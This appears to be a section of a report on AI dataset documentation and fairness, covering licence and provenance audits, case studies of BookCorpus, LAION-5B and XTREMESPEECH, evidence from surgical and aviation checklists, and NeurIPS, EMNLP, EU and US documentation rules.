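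The 700,000 figure is therefore evidence that platforms adopted a format. Like the automatic emissions sections on model cards, it is almost no evidence of how carefully practitioners document their work. A count of records with a completed annotatorDemographics field would be far more useful. Completed fields should become more common at least at NeurIPS, where dataset submissions must now include responsible-AI metadata (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*).

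Automatic records make datasets easier to find and load, and they provide a standard place to record provenance. But uploaders usually choose the licence listed in these records, and they often choose wrongly.

### The Data Provenance Initiative

The best evidence on wrong licences comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning experts who trace datasets back to their origins. The preprint of their first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), covers 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. Developers use these collections for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a language model learns to follow instructions. The experts recorded each dataset's licence, sources, creators and characteristics, partly by hand and partly with help from software.

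The published version of *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and had error rates of more than 50%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the second presumably applies only where a site listed a licence. Some errors made a dataset look freer to use than its creators intended. The audit sampled popular datasets, where errors spread furthest, so it cannot show how common such errors are among all datasets.

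In their second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2025) manually examined nearly 4,000 public datasets from 1990 to 2024. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the content they drew on carried non-commercial restrictions. The sources' restrictions had not carried over to the datasets' licences, just as the forum's terms were lost in the Nairobi example.

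The second audit is more relevant to fairness. The datasets cover 608 languages and 67 countries, and both numbers have grown over time. But measures of *relative* representation, which account for how evenly the data is spread, have not significantly improved since 2013. If creators add one hour of speech in each of 50 new languages and 10,000 hours in English, the number of languages rises by 50 while English becomes more dominant.

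This trend shows up only when comparing thousands of datasets, so no single dataset card could have revealed it. That is a strong argument for consistent provenance records. If creators had recorded languages and sources in a common format, the auditors could have skipped much of the manual work. However, the audit covers only public datasets, and companies' private training data may have a different mix.

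### Sixteen links out of 58

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traces licences from datasets to models to applications. It covers three permissive licences (MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause), which let people reuse and sell a work as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notice. "Permissive washing" is the paper's term for labelling something as free to use while leaving out those documents.

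They began with every model on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025 and narrowed the sample step by step.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| All models | 1,922,385 models |
| Models with at least one "like", plus the models they were built on | 152,246 models |
| Models they could link to a named dataset | 39,942 models, 10,193 datasets |
| Complete chains ending in an application on GitHub with at least one star | 6,664 models, 3,338 datasets, 28,516 applications |
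| Chains with a permissive label at all three stages | 4,077 models, 1,015 datasets, 16,408 applications |
| Datasets from those chains with both the full licence text and a copyright notice | 23 datasets |
| Links from properly licensed datasets to models | 58 links |
| Links where the model kept the dataset's notice | 16 links |

Few links qualified, mainly because 992 of the 1,015 datasets lacked the licence text, the notice or both, so models built on them could not pass on the missing documents. Large organisations did no better. Only seven of the 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, had both documents.

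Jewitt and colleagues suspect platform design is partly to blame. On GitHub, developers customarily put the licence in its own file, and 74.2% of the applications had both documents. On Hugging Face, uploaders usually enter the licence as a label on the card, and many apparently do nothing more. If this explanation is right, a platform could fix much of the problem by inserting the licence text automatically.

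The 16 links are 28% of the 58. Even if the 58 links were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests because links that start from the same few datasets are not independent. Jewitt and colleagues decline to extrapolate from the figure.

Jewitt and colleagues also set a strict test. A model passed only if its files repeated the wording of the dataset's copyright notice, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, so a model card that credited the dataset in other words would have failed. The researchers could trace all 58 links only because the model, or one it was built on, named the dataset in its metadata, and a reader could have used the same metadata. For the 42 models that failed, only the copyright notice was missing. Jewitt and colleagues do not claim to know whether a dataset's licence binds a model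 trained on it.

The share of models that list a training dataset, at the top of the table, matters more for fairness. It was only 7.1% across all models. Many of the others are probably experiments that nobody uses, but even among models with a "like" and their ancestors, the researchers could link only about 26% to a dataset. For the remaining models, the records give no starting point for finding out whose data shaped them.

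Provenance is harder to trace in applications. Of 2,104 links from properly licensed models to applications, 121 (5.8%) kept the model's notice. A programmer can still find the model's name in the application's code, as the researchers did, but a patient using a medical app cannot be expected to look there.

### What provenance does for fairness

A provenance record can show who is missing from a dataset, as the second audit did for languages. Hohensinner and colleagues suggest that developers could also use one to trace a bias they have detected to particular training data, and so tell whether it came from the data or from how they trained the model. The hospital records in the pneumonia example would allow similar tracing.

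Records of consent protect people in another way. If the app's developers knew that the Nairobi photograph came from a patients' forum, they could ask its owner for permission or leave it out. Groups with little power to object may be the most likely to have their data taken without consent, and improving a model's accuracy for them is a poor excuse for taking it.

But licensed data can still be badly skewed, as the mole example showed, and an auditor who checked only licences would approve it.

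Filtering data by licence can even make a skew worse. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues found that data in less widely spoken languages tends to have more restrictive licences. To use invented figures, if a company has 1,000 hours of English speech and 100 hours of Yoruba, and keeps only recordings with a clear commercial licence, it might retain 70% of the English and 20% of the Yoruba. Yoruba would then fall from 9.1% of the data to 2.8%. The company would have acted responsibly towards copyright holders, but it would probably build a worse product for Yoruba speakers. To avoid this, it would have to negotiate permission or pay for new recordings.

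Much of the recent work on provenance is about copyright. Jewitt and colleagues measure legal risk, the first audit by the Data Provenance Initiative includes legal guidance for developers, and Croissant requires a licence but no information about consent or demographics. Hohensinner and colleagues found that research on the data behind language models seldom discusses privacy. One likely reason for the focus on copyright is that copyright holders sue, while people whom a dataset underrepresents may never learn of it.

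The same records could help teams check fairness with little extra work. Each time a team filters, merges or crops a dataset, it could record how many examples of each group it had before and after. For instance, a filter that removes blurry or dark photographs might cut the share of images of dark-skinned people from 4% to 2%. The team would see this drop from the counts, but not from a log of the filter alone. It can count these images only if it has labelled skin tone.

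### Synthetic data

The origins of data are harder to record when a model produces it. Longpre, Singh and colleagues found that web crawls, social media and synthetic data have become the main sources for text, speech and video datasets. To produce synthetic data, a model may generate whole examples, such as invented conversations, or only add labels to examples that people supply.

The creator of a synthetic dataset can use Croissant to record which model generated the data, its version and the instructions it received. But if the developer keeps the model's training data secret, the creator cannot trace the sources any further. Hohensinner and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about sources "growing to a second layer", and warn that a model's biases can pass to any model trained on its output.

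Suppose the mole company uses an image generator to make 2,000 pictures of moles on dark skin. The share of its images showing dark skin rises from 4% to 20% (2,400 of 12,000), so the dataset looks much fairer on paper, although it contains no information from any new patients. If the generator learned mostly from pictures of light skin, it may have produced light-skinned patients' moles against a darker background, and software trained on these images could still miss the disease in real patients.

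Synthetic images can be useful, especially when real ones are scarce, but only a test on real patients can show whether they helped. The company should count real and synthetic images separately and keep the synthetic ones out of its test set. That test set would have only 40 images of dark skin, which is too few to show whether the synthetic images helped. If the record gave only the combined total of 2,400, a reader would have no reason to ask for more real images.

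## Three datasets whose contents were checked against their documentation

Large audits of cards and licences rarely involve examining the data itself. Researchers have checked the contents of three well-known datasets more closely. BookCorpus had almost no documentation, LAION-5B had a full datasheet, and XTREMESPEECH had a careful data statement. Each dataset had a serious problem that users could easily have missed.

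### BookCorpus: a datasheet written by outsiders

BookCorpus is a collection of books from Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks. In 2015, the researchers who assembled it described it in a short paragraph and six summary statistics. Developers have used it to train more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT and some of OpenAI's GPT models.

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, which had none. The dataset's creators had stopped distributing it, but Bandy and Vincent downloaded the files through a security flaw on the creators' website and then reported the flaw. The files contained 984,846,357 words, exactly the published number, so they were probably the original version or very close to it. Bandy and Vincent compared them with BookCorpusOpen, a recreation from 2020, and with the details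 of 411,826 books listed on Smashwords in April 2021.

The 11,038 files contained only 7,185 different books, six of which appeared five times each. The copies were in different genre folders, so the creators had probably saved each book once for every genre it belonged to.

Many books contained notices that should have kept them out of a free dataset. One notice appeared 788 times and told readers who had not bought the book to buy their own copy. Another appeared 111 times and prohibited redistribution, even for non-commercial purposes. The dataset's creators do not seem to have asked the authors for permission, and one author later said, "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

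The mix of genres matters most for fairness. Romance made up 26.1% of the files, compared with 16.0% of the books on Smashwords. The skew looks larger without the duplicates, because romance then makes up 40% of the 7,185 unique books. The 2,880 files in the romance folder must all be different books, since a folder can't hold two files with the same name. The comparison with Smashwords is rough, because the Smashwords figure dates from 2021 and includes short and paid books that BookCorpus excluded. Bandy and Vincent worry that a model trained on many novels with tags like "alpha male" and "submissive female" would repeat gender stereotypes, but they did not test any models.

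Outsiders could count the books but could not reconstruct how the creators had built the dataset. The datasheet lists "unknown" for who collected the data, exactly when they collected it, and whether anyone kept the raw files.

The datasheet also came too late to influence BERT, which already had over 17,000 citations. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues cite the datasheet as evidence of problems with dataset documentation, but there is no clear evidence that it led any developer to remove the duplicates or rebalance the genres. BookCorpusOpen has a smaller share of romance, at 18.0%, but it came out before the datasheet.

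### LAION-5B: a datasheet that missed illegal images

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released it in 2022. The paper *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) includes a datasheet with 59 numbered questions. Some of the answers follow.

| Subject | Answer in the datasheet |
|---|---|
| Disturbing content | The data includes sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, which LAION tagged and kept for safety researchers |
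| Ethical review | A university office said that the work did not need its review, and conference reviewers found no serious ethical issues |
| Cleaning | LAION removed certain images for safety reasons |
| Unsuitable uses | Any model in production, as well as military and surveillance tasks |
| Regulatory restrictions on the data | "No" |

None of the answers mentioned illegal images. The paper's main text explained that LAION had used an AI model to filter out illegal content, and warned that automatic filters were likely to let some harmful images through. The standard datasheet has no direct question about whether a dataset is lawful.

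Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) reported that the links included child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He mainly compared hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the images, with child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse images. He also used classifiers and searched for images similar to those already found. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the matches to child-protection organisations without viewing the images. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* puts the number of suspected instances at more than 3,000, of which Thiel's report counted 1,008 as validated.

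LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023 (LAION, 2023). It reissued LAION-5B as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, after checking it against about 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and further hashes from Thiel. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008, and that many of the others were probably dead. To get either of the two versions of Re-LAION-5B, users must give their affiliation and agree to use the data for research.

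The 2,236 links were about one in every 2.6 million in the dataset. Someone checking images at random would have had to look at about 7.8 million for a 95% chance of finding one. Careful reading and spot checks, which are enough to answer most datasheet questions, would have been very unlikely to find the problem. LAION now says that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommends hash lists for anyone building a dataset from the web. A datasheet could help by asking whether the creators had used them, and when.

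Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) presents the case as an extreme example of developers not having or sharing clear records of their training data. That is a fair criticism of many companies, but an outsider could check LAION's links because LAION had published them.

The datasheet's warning about production use had little effect. The same paper listed Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, among the models trained on parts of the dataset, and LAION chose a licence that permits commercial use. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Copies of the original dataset are hard to recall because no central body hosts the images.

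### XTREMESPEECH: an average that hid weak labels

XTREMESPEECH is a dataset for training software to recognise hateful posts. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues had 13 fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collect 20,297 passages and label each as derogatory, exclusionary (roughly, inciting discrimination) or dangerous (inciting violence). The researchers thought platforms should usually remove exclusionary and dangerous passages. They chose local fact-checkers because outsiders might not understand the context. In their data statement, they describe the sources, the languages and the annotators' backgrounds, and acknowledge that nobody recorded the demographics of the people who wrote the posts.

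Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, one language at a time. They call XTREMESPEECH's documentation "otherwise exemplary" but draw attention to the annotators' agreement in Kenya, a kappa of only 0.13. Kappa measures how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

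κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two Kenyan annotators chose the same label for 58.1% of the passages they both rated. Their kappa was 0.13, which implies that they would have agreed on about 52% by chance.

Maronikolakis and colleagues had already published this figure in an appendix, where they described Kenya's agreement as acceptable. Two of the other countries had even lower scores, which the audit did not discuss because it covered only three languages.

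| Country | Annotators | Passages given the same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 68.2% | 0.35 |
| Kenya | 2 | 58.1% | 0.13 |
| India | 4 | 39.6% | 0.11 |
| Brazil | 3 | 85.9% | 0.08 |
| All | 13 | 63.0% | 0.23 |

The main text of the paper gives only the overall kappa of 0.23, and the data statement gives no kappa. The overall figure is higher than those for three of the four countries and their average of 0.17, partly because the mix of labels varied by country. Over 90% of the Brazilian passages were derogatory, compared with about half of the German ones. Pooling the countries counts some of this difference as agreement beyond chance, even though it doesn't make annotators from the same country more likely to agree about a passage.

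When one Kenyan annotator chose a label that called for removal, the other did so only 43% of the time. Software trained on these labels might delete legitimate posts or leave threats online, depending on which annotator's judgement it learned.

The researchers disagree about the cause. Maronikolakis and colleagues point out that the dataset contains no neutral passages, so annotators had only the hard distinctions to make. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, which they think do not match distinctions that Kenyan annotators share. The annotators did disagree about whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, two large and politically powerful groups, counted as minorities, and the team added a category to settle it. But that disagreement was about the targets of posts, not their severity. With only two annotators, it is hard to tell a flaw in the categories from one person's habits.

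Even a figure for Kenya may be too broad, because only 405 of the 5,181 Kenyan passages are entirely in Swahili. Another 2,695 are entirely in English, and the rest mix the two languages. Onuoha and colleagues count the 0.13 figure as evidence about Swahili, although it covers all three kinds of passage.

Onuoha and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere in their audit. Only six of the 25 language-specific parts they examined had their own agreement figure. UbuntuGuard's creators translated policy documents into Hausa and Swahili by the same procedure. The Swahili versions scored 93.30 for translation quality and the Hausa versions 66.37. The creators released both, although they had set a minimum score of 70. The paper on another dataset, TukaBench, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release contains 300.

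Onuoha and colleagues recommend that creators publish the size, origin and annotator agreement for each language. They acknowledge that in their audit only one person assessed each part, and that they did not measure how reliable those assessments were.

### What could have caught each problem earlier

| Dataset | Documentation by its creators | What users could miss | What could have caught it |
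|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | A paragraph and six statistics | Duplicates, copyright notices and too much romance | An ordinary datasheet |
| LAION-5B | A full datasheet | Links to illegal images | Hash matching before release |
| XTREMESPEECH | A data statement, with agreement by country in an appendix | Weak agreement in three of the four countries | Agreement by country and language in the data statement |

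A rule that every dataset must have a datasheet would have helped only with BookCorpus. LAION followed the format and still needed a technical check that the format did not include. The XTREMESPEECH team had already calculated agreement by country, so adding those figures to the data statement would have taken almost no work. Finer reporting has limits, though, because figures for very small groups are unreliable and readers may skip a table with hundreds of rows.

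### Why successful documentation is hard to study

Cases like these attract attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often documentation fails or works. If a creator notices a problem while filling in a datasheet and fixes it before release, there is usually no scandal to investigate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 creators, datasheets might lead 50 to fix a serious problem, while three others release harmful datasets despite completing one. Most of the published cases would probably be about those three. Google's dataset of Wikipedia biographies, which its creators reconsidered while documenting it, is a rare published success.

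We also can't tell from a single case what would have happened with better documentation. If BookCorpus had come with a datasheet in 2015, BERT's developers might have removed the duplicates, or they might have used the books as they were. The second is plausible, given how little LAION's explicit warning achieved.

To find the successes, researchers would have to look at datasets before publication. A conference that requires documentation could keep the first submitted version of each dataset, compare it with the published one and ask the creators what prompted each change.

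## What happened where checklists and disclosure became compulsory

Hospitals and airlines made checklists compulsory before anyone in AI did, and researchers have studied the results more closely there than in AI. They have counted deaths before and after hospitals adopted a checklist, and watched pilots use theirs in the cockpit.

### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization in eight cities, including Toronto, Manila, London and Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has had any necessary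 antibiotics within the past hour. Each hospital had a local project leader and management support, and fitted the checklist into its own routine.

The results persuaded health authorities around the world. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 Ontario hospitals during a three-month period before each one adopted a checklist and another afterwards.

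| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither of the changes in Ontario was statistically significant. If the small fall in deaths was real, the checklist prevented about one death in every 1,700 operations. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they don't show that the checklist was useless, but they rule out a reduction close to the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

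### Why Ontario's results were so different

Many experts blamed the way Ontario's hospitals used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but the person recording this was often a nurse in the operating room. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health was among those who doubted the reports, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell there only among patients whose checklist was complete. That comparison overstates the checklist's benefit, however, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

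Another explanation is that compulsion produces less commitment. Urbach told HospiMedica (*Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*) that a checklist can change a hospital's culture when motivated staff develop it, but may not when a government imposes it. His own data offer little support for this, because hospitals that adopted the checklist early, where staff were presumably keener, did no better than those that waited. Nearly all the hospitals also ran some kind of educational programme. However, the province did not require formal team training, which had accompanied the checklist in several of the successful studies.

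The original study may also have exaggerated the benefit. In their reply to critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), the Ontario researchers wrote that few had considered this possibility. In a before-and-after study, other changes can look like the effect of a checklist, and people may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. The reported benefit was larger than the combined effect of the checklist's individual steps. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after study, but it covered almost every hospital in the province, so it did not depend on volunteers.

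Ontario's hospitals also had less to gain. Before the 2009 study, none of its eight hospitals held formal team briefings, and two did not routinely monitor patients' blood oxygen during surgery, which had been standard in North America for decades. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference of only about five deaths, which could easily be due to chance. The two studies' results on deaths may therefore differ less than their headline figures suggest. The difference in complications is harder to explain, since these fell significantly even in the four wealthier hospitals, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Ontario's figures for complications came from administrative records, which are less reliable than following patients individually.

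Several of these explanations are probably partly right. The most useful finding for anyone designing a compulsory AI checklist is that hospitals could report almost perfect compliance while patients benefited little, if at all.

### Pilots who answered without looking

Researchers have observed in detail how airline pilots use checklists, but they have not compared accident rates with and without them.

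For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation from procedure he could see. Of the 899 he counted, 194 involved checklists. Pilots left out items, ran the list from memory or responded to an item without looking at the control. Pilots are supposed to set the controls first and then use the checklist to verify them, but some set the controls while reading the list, which left nothing to catch a mistake.

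These lapses were rare relative to the number of opportunities. One airline's checklists had 197 items per flight, and Dismukes and Berman put the error rate at well under 1%. Most deviations also had no visible consequence. But crews caught or discussed only 14% of the checklist deviations. Rank seemed to matter. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations of all kinds, while first officers who were monitoring caught 12.1%.

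Degani and Wiener, in *Cockpit Checklists*, watched 42 crews on 72 flights and saw similar habits. Some pilots called out several items in one "chunk" and got the answers back together. On some night flights, a pilot took out the checklist card but never turned on a light to read it. Others touched the card without picking it up. Long checklists encouraged shortcuts. Degani and Wiener were studying the problem because investigators had recently named checklist misuse as a probable cause of three major accidents within 25 months, and they did not set out to estimate how common these habits were.

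The researchers report no objections to checklists from these pilots, whose own lives depended on the result. Repetition is evidently enough to make people complete a checklist without really checking, even when they aren't cynical about it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most items on a cockpit or surgical checklist, such as the position of the flaps, have a correct answer that a second person can quickly confirm. Fairness work has few such items, which is one reason Madaio and colleagues preferred structural engineering as a model.

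Some fairness items do resemble cockpit items, though. A colleague can confirm that the mole company has reported error rates separately for dark and light skin, or that the test set has the number of images the team specified. A company could make such items compulsory, have someone outside the team verify them, and leave the harder questions for discussion. The aviation research suggests keeping the compulsory list short.

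AI teams also use checklists far less often than pilots do. A team that completes one every few months has less chance to fall into a routine but also gets less practice. The difference between captains and first officers probably applies to AI teams too, since the practitioners Madaio et al. interviewed described similar difficulty challenging senior colleagues.

Even a firm estimate of how many deaths a surgical checklist prevents would not help estimate how much a fairness checklist reduces the gap in error rates between groups. The evaluation method, however, could be applied to AI. Urbach and colleagues could evaluate Ontario's policy because the province already recorded deaths and complications, whether or not anyone had completed a checklist. Outside a few areas such as face recognition, there is no comparable public record of how AI products perform for different groups.

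### What NeurIPS requires of dataset papers

Academic conferences have gone further than most employers in making AI documentation compulsory. A conference can refuse to publish a paper, and publication matters a great deal to a researcher's career.

NeurIPS gradually tightened its rules for dataset papers. It created a separate track for them in 2021 and encouraged authors to use datasheets or similar formats. In 2022 it required authors to specify a valid licence, according to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025). In 2025 NeurIPS received 1,995 submissions to the track and introduced strict rules on hosting data in lasting public repositories (NeurIPS, 2025, *From Art to Science in AI Evaluations*). Authors already had to supply a machine-readable Croissant file when Vanschoren and colleagues announced in 2026 that it must also contain responsible-AI information.

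The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines describe what authors must enter. These are the main subjects, with what the company in the mole example could write for each.

| Subject | What the authors must cover | What the mole company could write |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps in the data and uses to avoid | Don't use the test set to judge accuracy on dark skin |
| Biases | Groups that are over- or underrepresented, and how this may affect a model | Only 4% of images show dark skin, so a model may miss disease there |
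| Sensitive information | Personal details such as age, language or health | Medical images, with skin tone labelled |
| Use cases | Uses for which there is evidence that the data is valid, and uses for which there is none | Evidence for light skin only |
| Social impact | Benefits, risks of misuse and effects on particular communities | Patients with dark skin may get false reassurance |
| Provenance | Source datasets, and how people or software collected, cleaned and labelled the data | Which clinics supplied the images and how many doctors labelled them |

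The entry on biases is better suited to finding fairness problems than most of the datasheet questions, because it requires authors to connect a gap in the data to its effect on a model. Heger and colleagues had recommended this after practitioners failed to make the connection on their own. The list has no separate entry for consent, although authors can describe it under collection.

Omitting the information may be grounds for rejection, but reviewers only have to check that it is present, and the conference's validation software checks that the file is valid and complete. Neither check would detect a false or empty statement such as "no known biases". *Datasheets Aren't Enough* had already objected that the earlier rules mainly called for descriptions of the data and did little to establish its quality.

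### Did authors comply before the rule?

No one can yet compare papers from before and after the 2026 requirement, but some evidence exists about the years when NeurIPS only encouraged documentation. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) analysed 232 NeurIPS dataset papers from 2021 to 2023 and a sample of papers from journals that publish datasets.

| What the paper documents | Data journals | NeurIPS |
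|---|---|---|
| How the creators validated the labels | 30.46% | 61.23% |
| Speech context, for language datasets | 17.21% | 72.22% |

Both subjects matter for fairness because unreliable labels or an unrecorded dialect can make a model worse for some groups. Encouragement could explain the gap, but there are other possible causes. NeurIPS authors build datasets for machine learning, while many journal authors collect data for other sciences and may never have heard of datasheets. The researchers also based their list of subjects on the frameworks that NeurIPS recommends, so papers that followed the conference's advice were bound to do well.

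Large gaps also remained where documentation was only encouraged, such as the missing datasheets that Bhardwaj and colleagues found. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* found that the provenance of the track's datasets was often unclear.

The papers that Arda and colleagues used to test their extraction software offer a rough baseline for judging the new rule, though they describe popular datasets on Hugging Face, not NeurIPS submissions in particular. In the 102 papers that people checked by hand, 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields had no information, compared with 11.9% of the basic fields. Across all 602 papers, more than 90% described the data's limitations and a similar share described its uses, so requiring these will change little. Fewer than 25% reported when the data was collected, which the new rules cover under provenance. If almost all NeurIPS papers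 start reporting collection dates, the requirement will at least have changed what authors write.

The rule has also made submission harder for some authors. Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of authors in the 2025 track reported difficulties with submission, mostly because of hosting and the Croissant file. The conference has since added the responsible-AI fields, though it now offers an online editor to help with them.

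### 73,922 answers to a compulsory checklist

The best evidence on how researchers answer compulsory questions comes from EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. EMNLP requires authors to complete a checklist on responsible research, and in 2025 it published the answers for every accepted paper. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers.

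The checklist has 23 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Several concern fairness or the treatment of people, such as whether the paper documents the demographic groups in a dataset, how participants gave consent and what they were paid. For the detailed questions, authors have to point to the relevant section of the paper if they answer "yes" and explain why if they answer "no".

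Jinnath and Zhao judged 44.9% of the explanations for answering "no" to be poor or in bad faith, because they were very short or missing. In about 6% of the checklists, the answer to a general question contradicted the answers to the detailed questions below it. All of these papers had been accepted, so reviewers either missed these faults or did not think them serious enough for rejection.

Jinnath and Zhao also report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. This figure is harder to interpret, because a paper on making software run faster, for example, may have few risks to discuss, and "no" may be an honest answer. A checklist in which everyone answered "yes" would be more suspicious. An earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which Jinnath and Zhao cite, found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. That may be because better papers earn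 more of them, but it still gives authors who notice the pattern some reason to prefer "yes". Some authors in that study had given the same answer to every question.

The design of the checklist contributes to the problem. Authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" to a general question do not have to justify their answers to the questions under it. This saves authors whose research had no human participants from writing five pointless explanations, but it also makes "no" the quickest answer for anyone in a hurry.

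Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations and closer scrutiny of risks. A minimum would eliminate blank answers, but authors could easily meet it with padding, especially now that language models can write it. Scrutiny is more promising, since reviewers could check a random sample of answers against the papers, and the conference could return papers with contradictory answers. Software could find the contradictions before authors submit.

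These authors were academic and industry researchers describing finished papers, so their answers do not show how a product team would treat a checklist during development. But the study confirms part of what practitioners told Madaio and colleagues they feared. Many people write as little as they can when an institution requires an answer and nobody examines it. Still, more than half of the explanations were adequate by Jinnath and Zhao's standard, a higher share than is usual in voluntary documentation on these subjects.

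### The EU AI Act's two duties

Governments have started to require documentation from companies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two separate duties that concern training data.

| | Article 10 | Article 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software and many medical devices | Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
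| What they must do | Examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them | Publish a summary of the content they used for training |
| Who can see the result | Mainly regulators, who can request the technical documentation | Anyone |

Article 10 is much closer to a fairness checklist. It requires data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. The mole software would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device, and a company that sold it to the general public would have trouble defending a dataset with 4% dark skin. The article also permits providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias. This eases the conflict that users of earlier checklists faced between protecting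 privacy and comparing groups.

Like the Microsoft checklist, Article 10 sets no numerical threshold, so its effect will depend on technical standards and on how strictly regulators interpret words like "sufficiently". The Act originally applied the duty to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, it is too early to know whether the duty makes systems fairer.

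The duty in Article 53 began in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Companies must name the main public datasets they used, list the websites they scraped most heavily, and describe in more general terms any data they licensed, took from users or generated with other models. They must also explain how they respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content.

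### California and Colorado

California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, resembles Article 53. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law covers only generative systems, so it would not apply to software that merely classifies moles or ranks job applicants, although Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe it as applying to all AI developers.

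Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, was closer to Article 10. It covered systems that make or strongly influence important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and required developers to describe how they had examined their data for possible bias. The Act mentioned dataset cards only as one example of how developers could inform the businesses that use their systems, though Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues write that it requires data cards for high-risk models. Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026.

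Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues contrast these state laws with the federal level, where two successive administrations have called for better information about data but have not chosen a documentation framework or set up oversight to ensure compliance.

### Would a public summary let a reader judge fairness?

Suppose the start-up with the mole app builds it on a general-purpose model that can interpret images, and the model's developer has published a summary that follows the EU template exactly. The start-up could learn from the summary that the training data included several well-known image datasets, a long list of websites and some synthetic pictures. If most of the websites were American, it might suspect that the data included few images of patients from Africa or Asia.

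The start-up could not learn how many of the images showed skin, or how many showed dark skin, because the template does not require such counts. California's law does not require them either. Even a summary that met every requirement would therefore leave the start-up unable to judge whether the model was likely to be fair for its patients. It would have to test the app on its own images, including enough of dark skin to measure an error rate.

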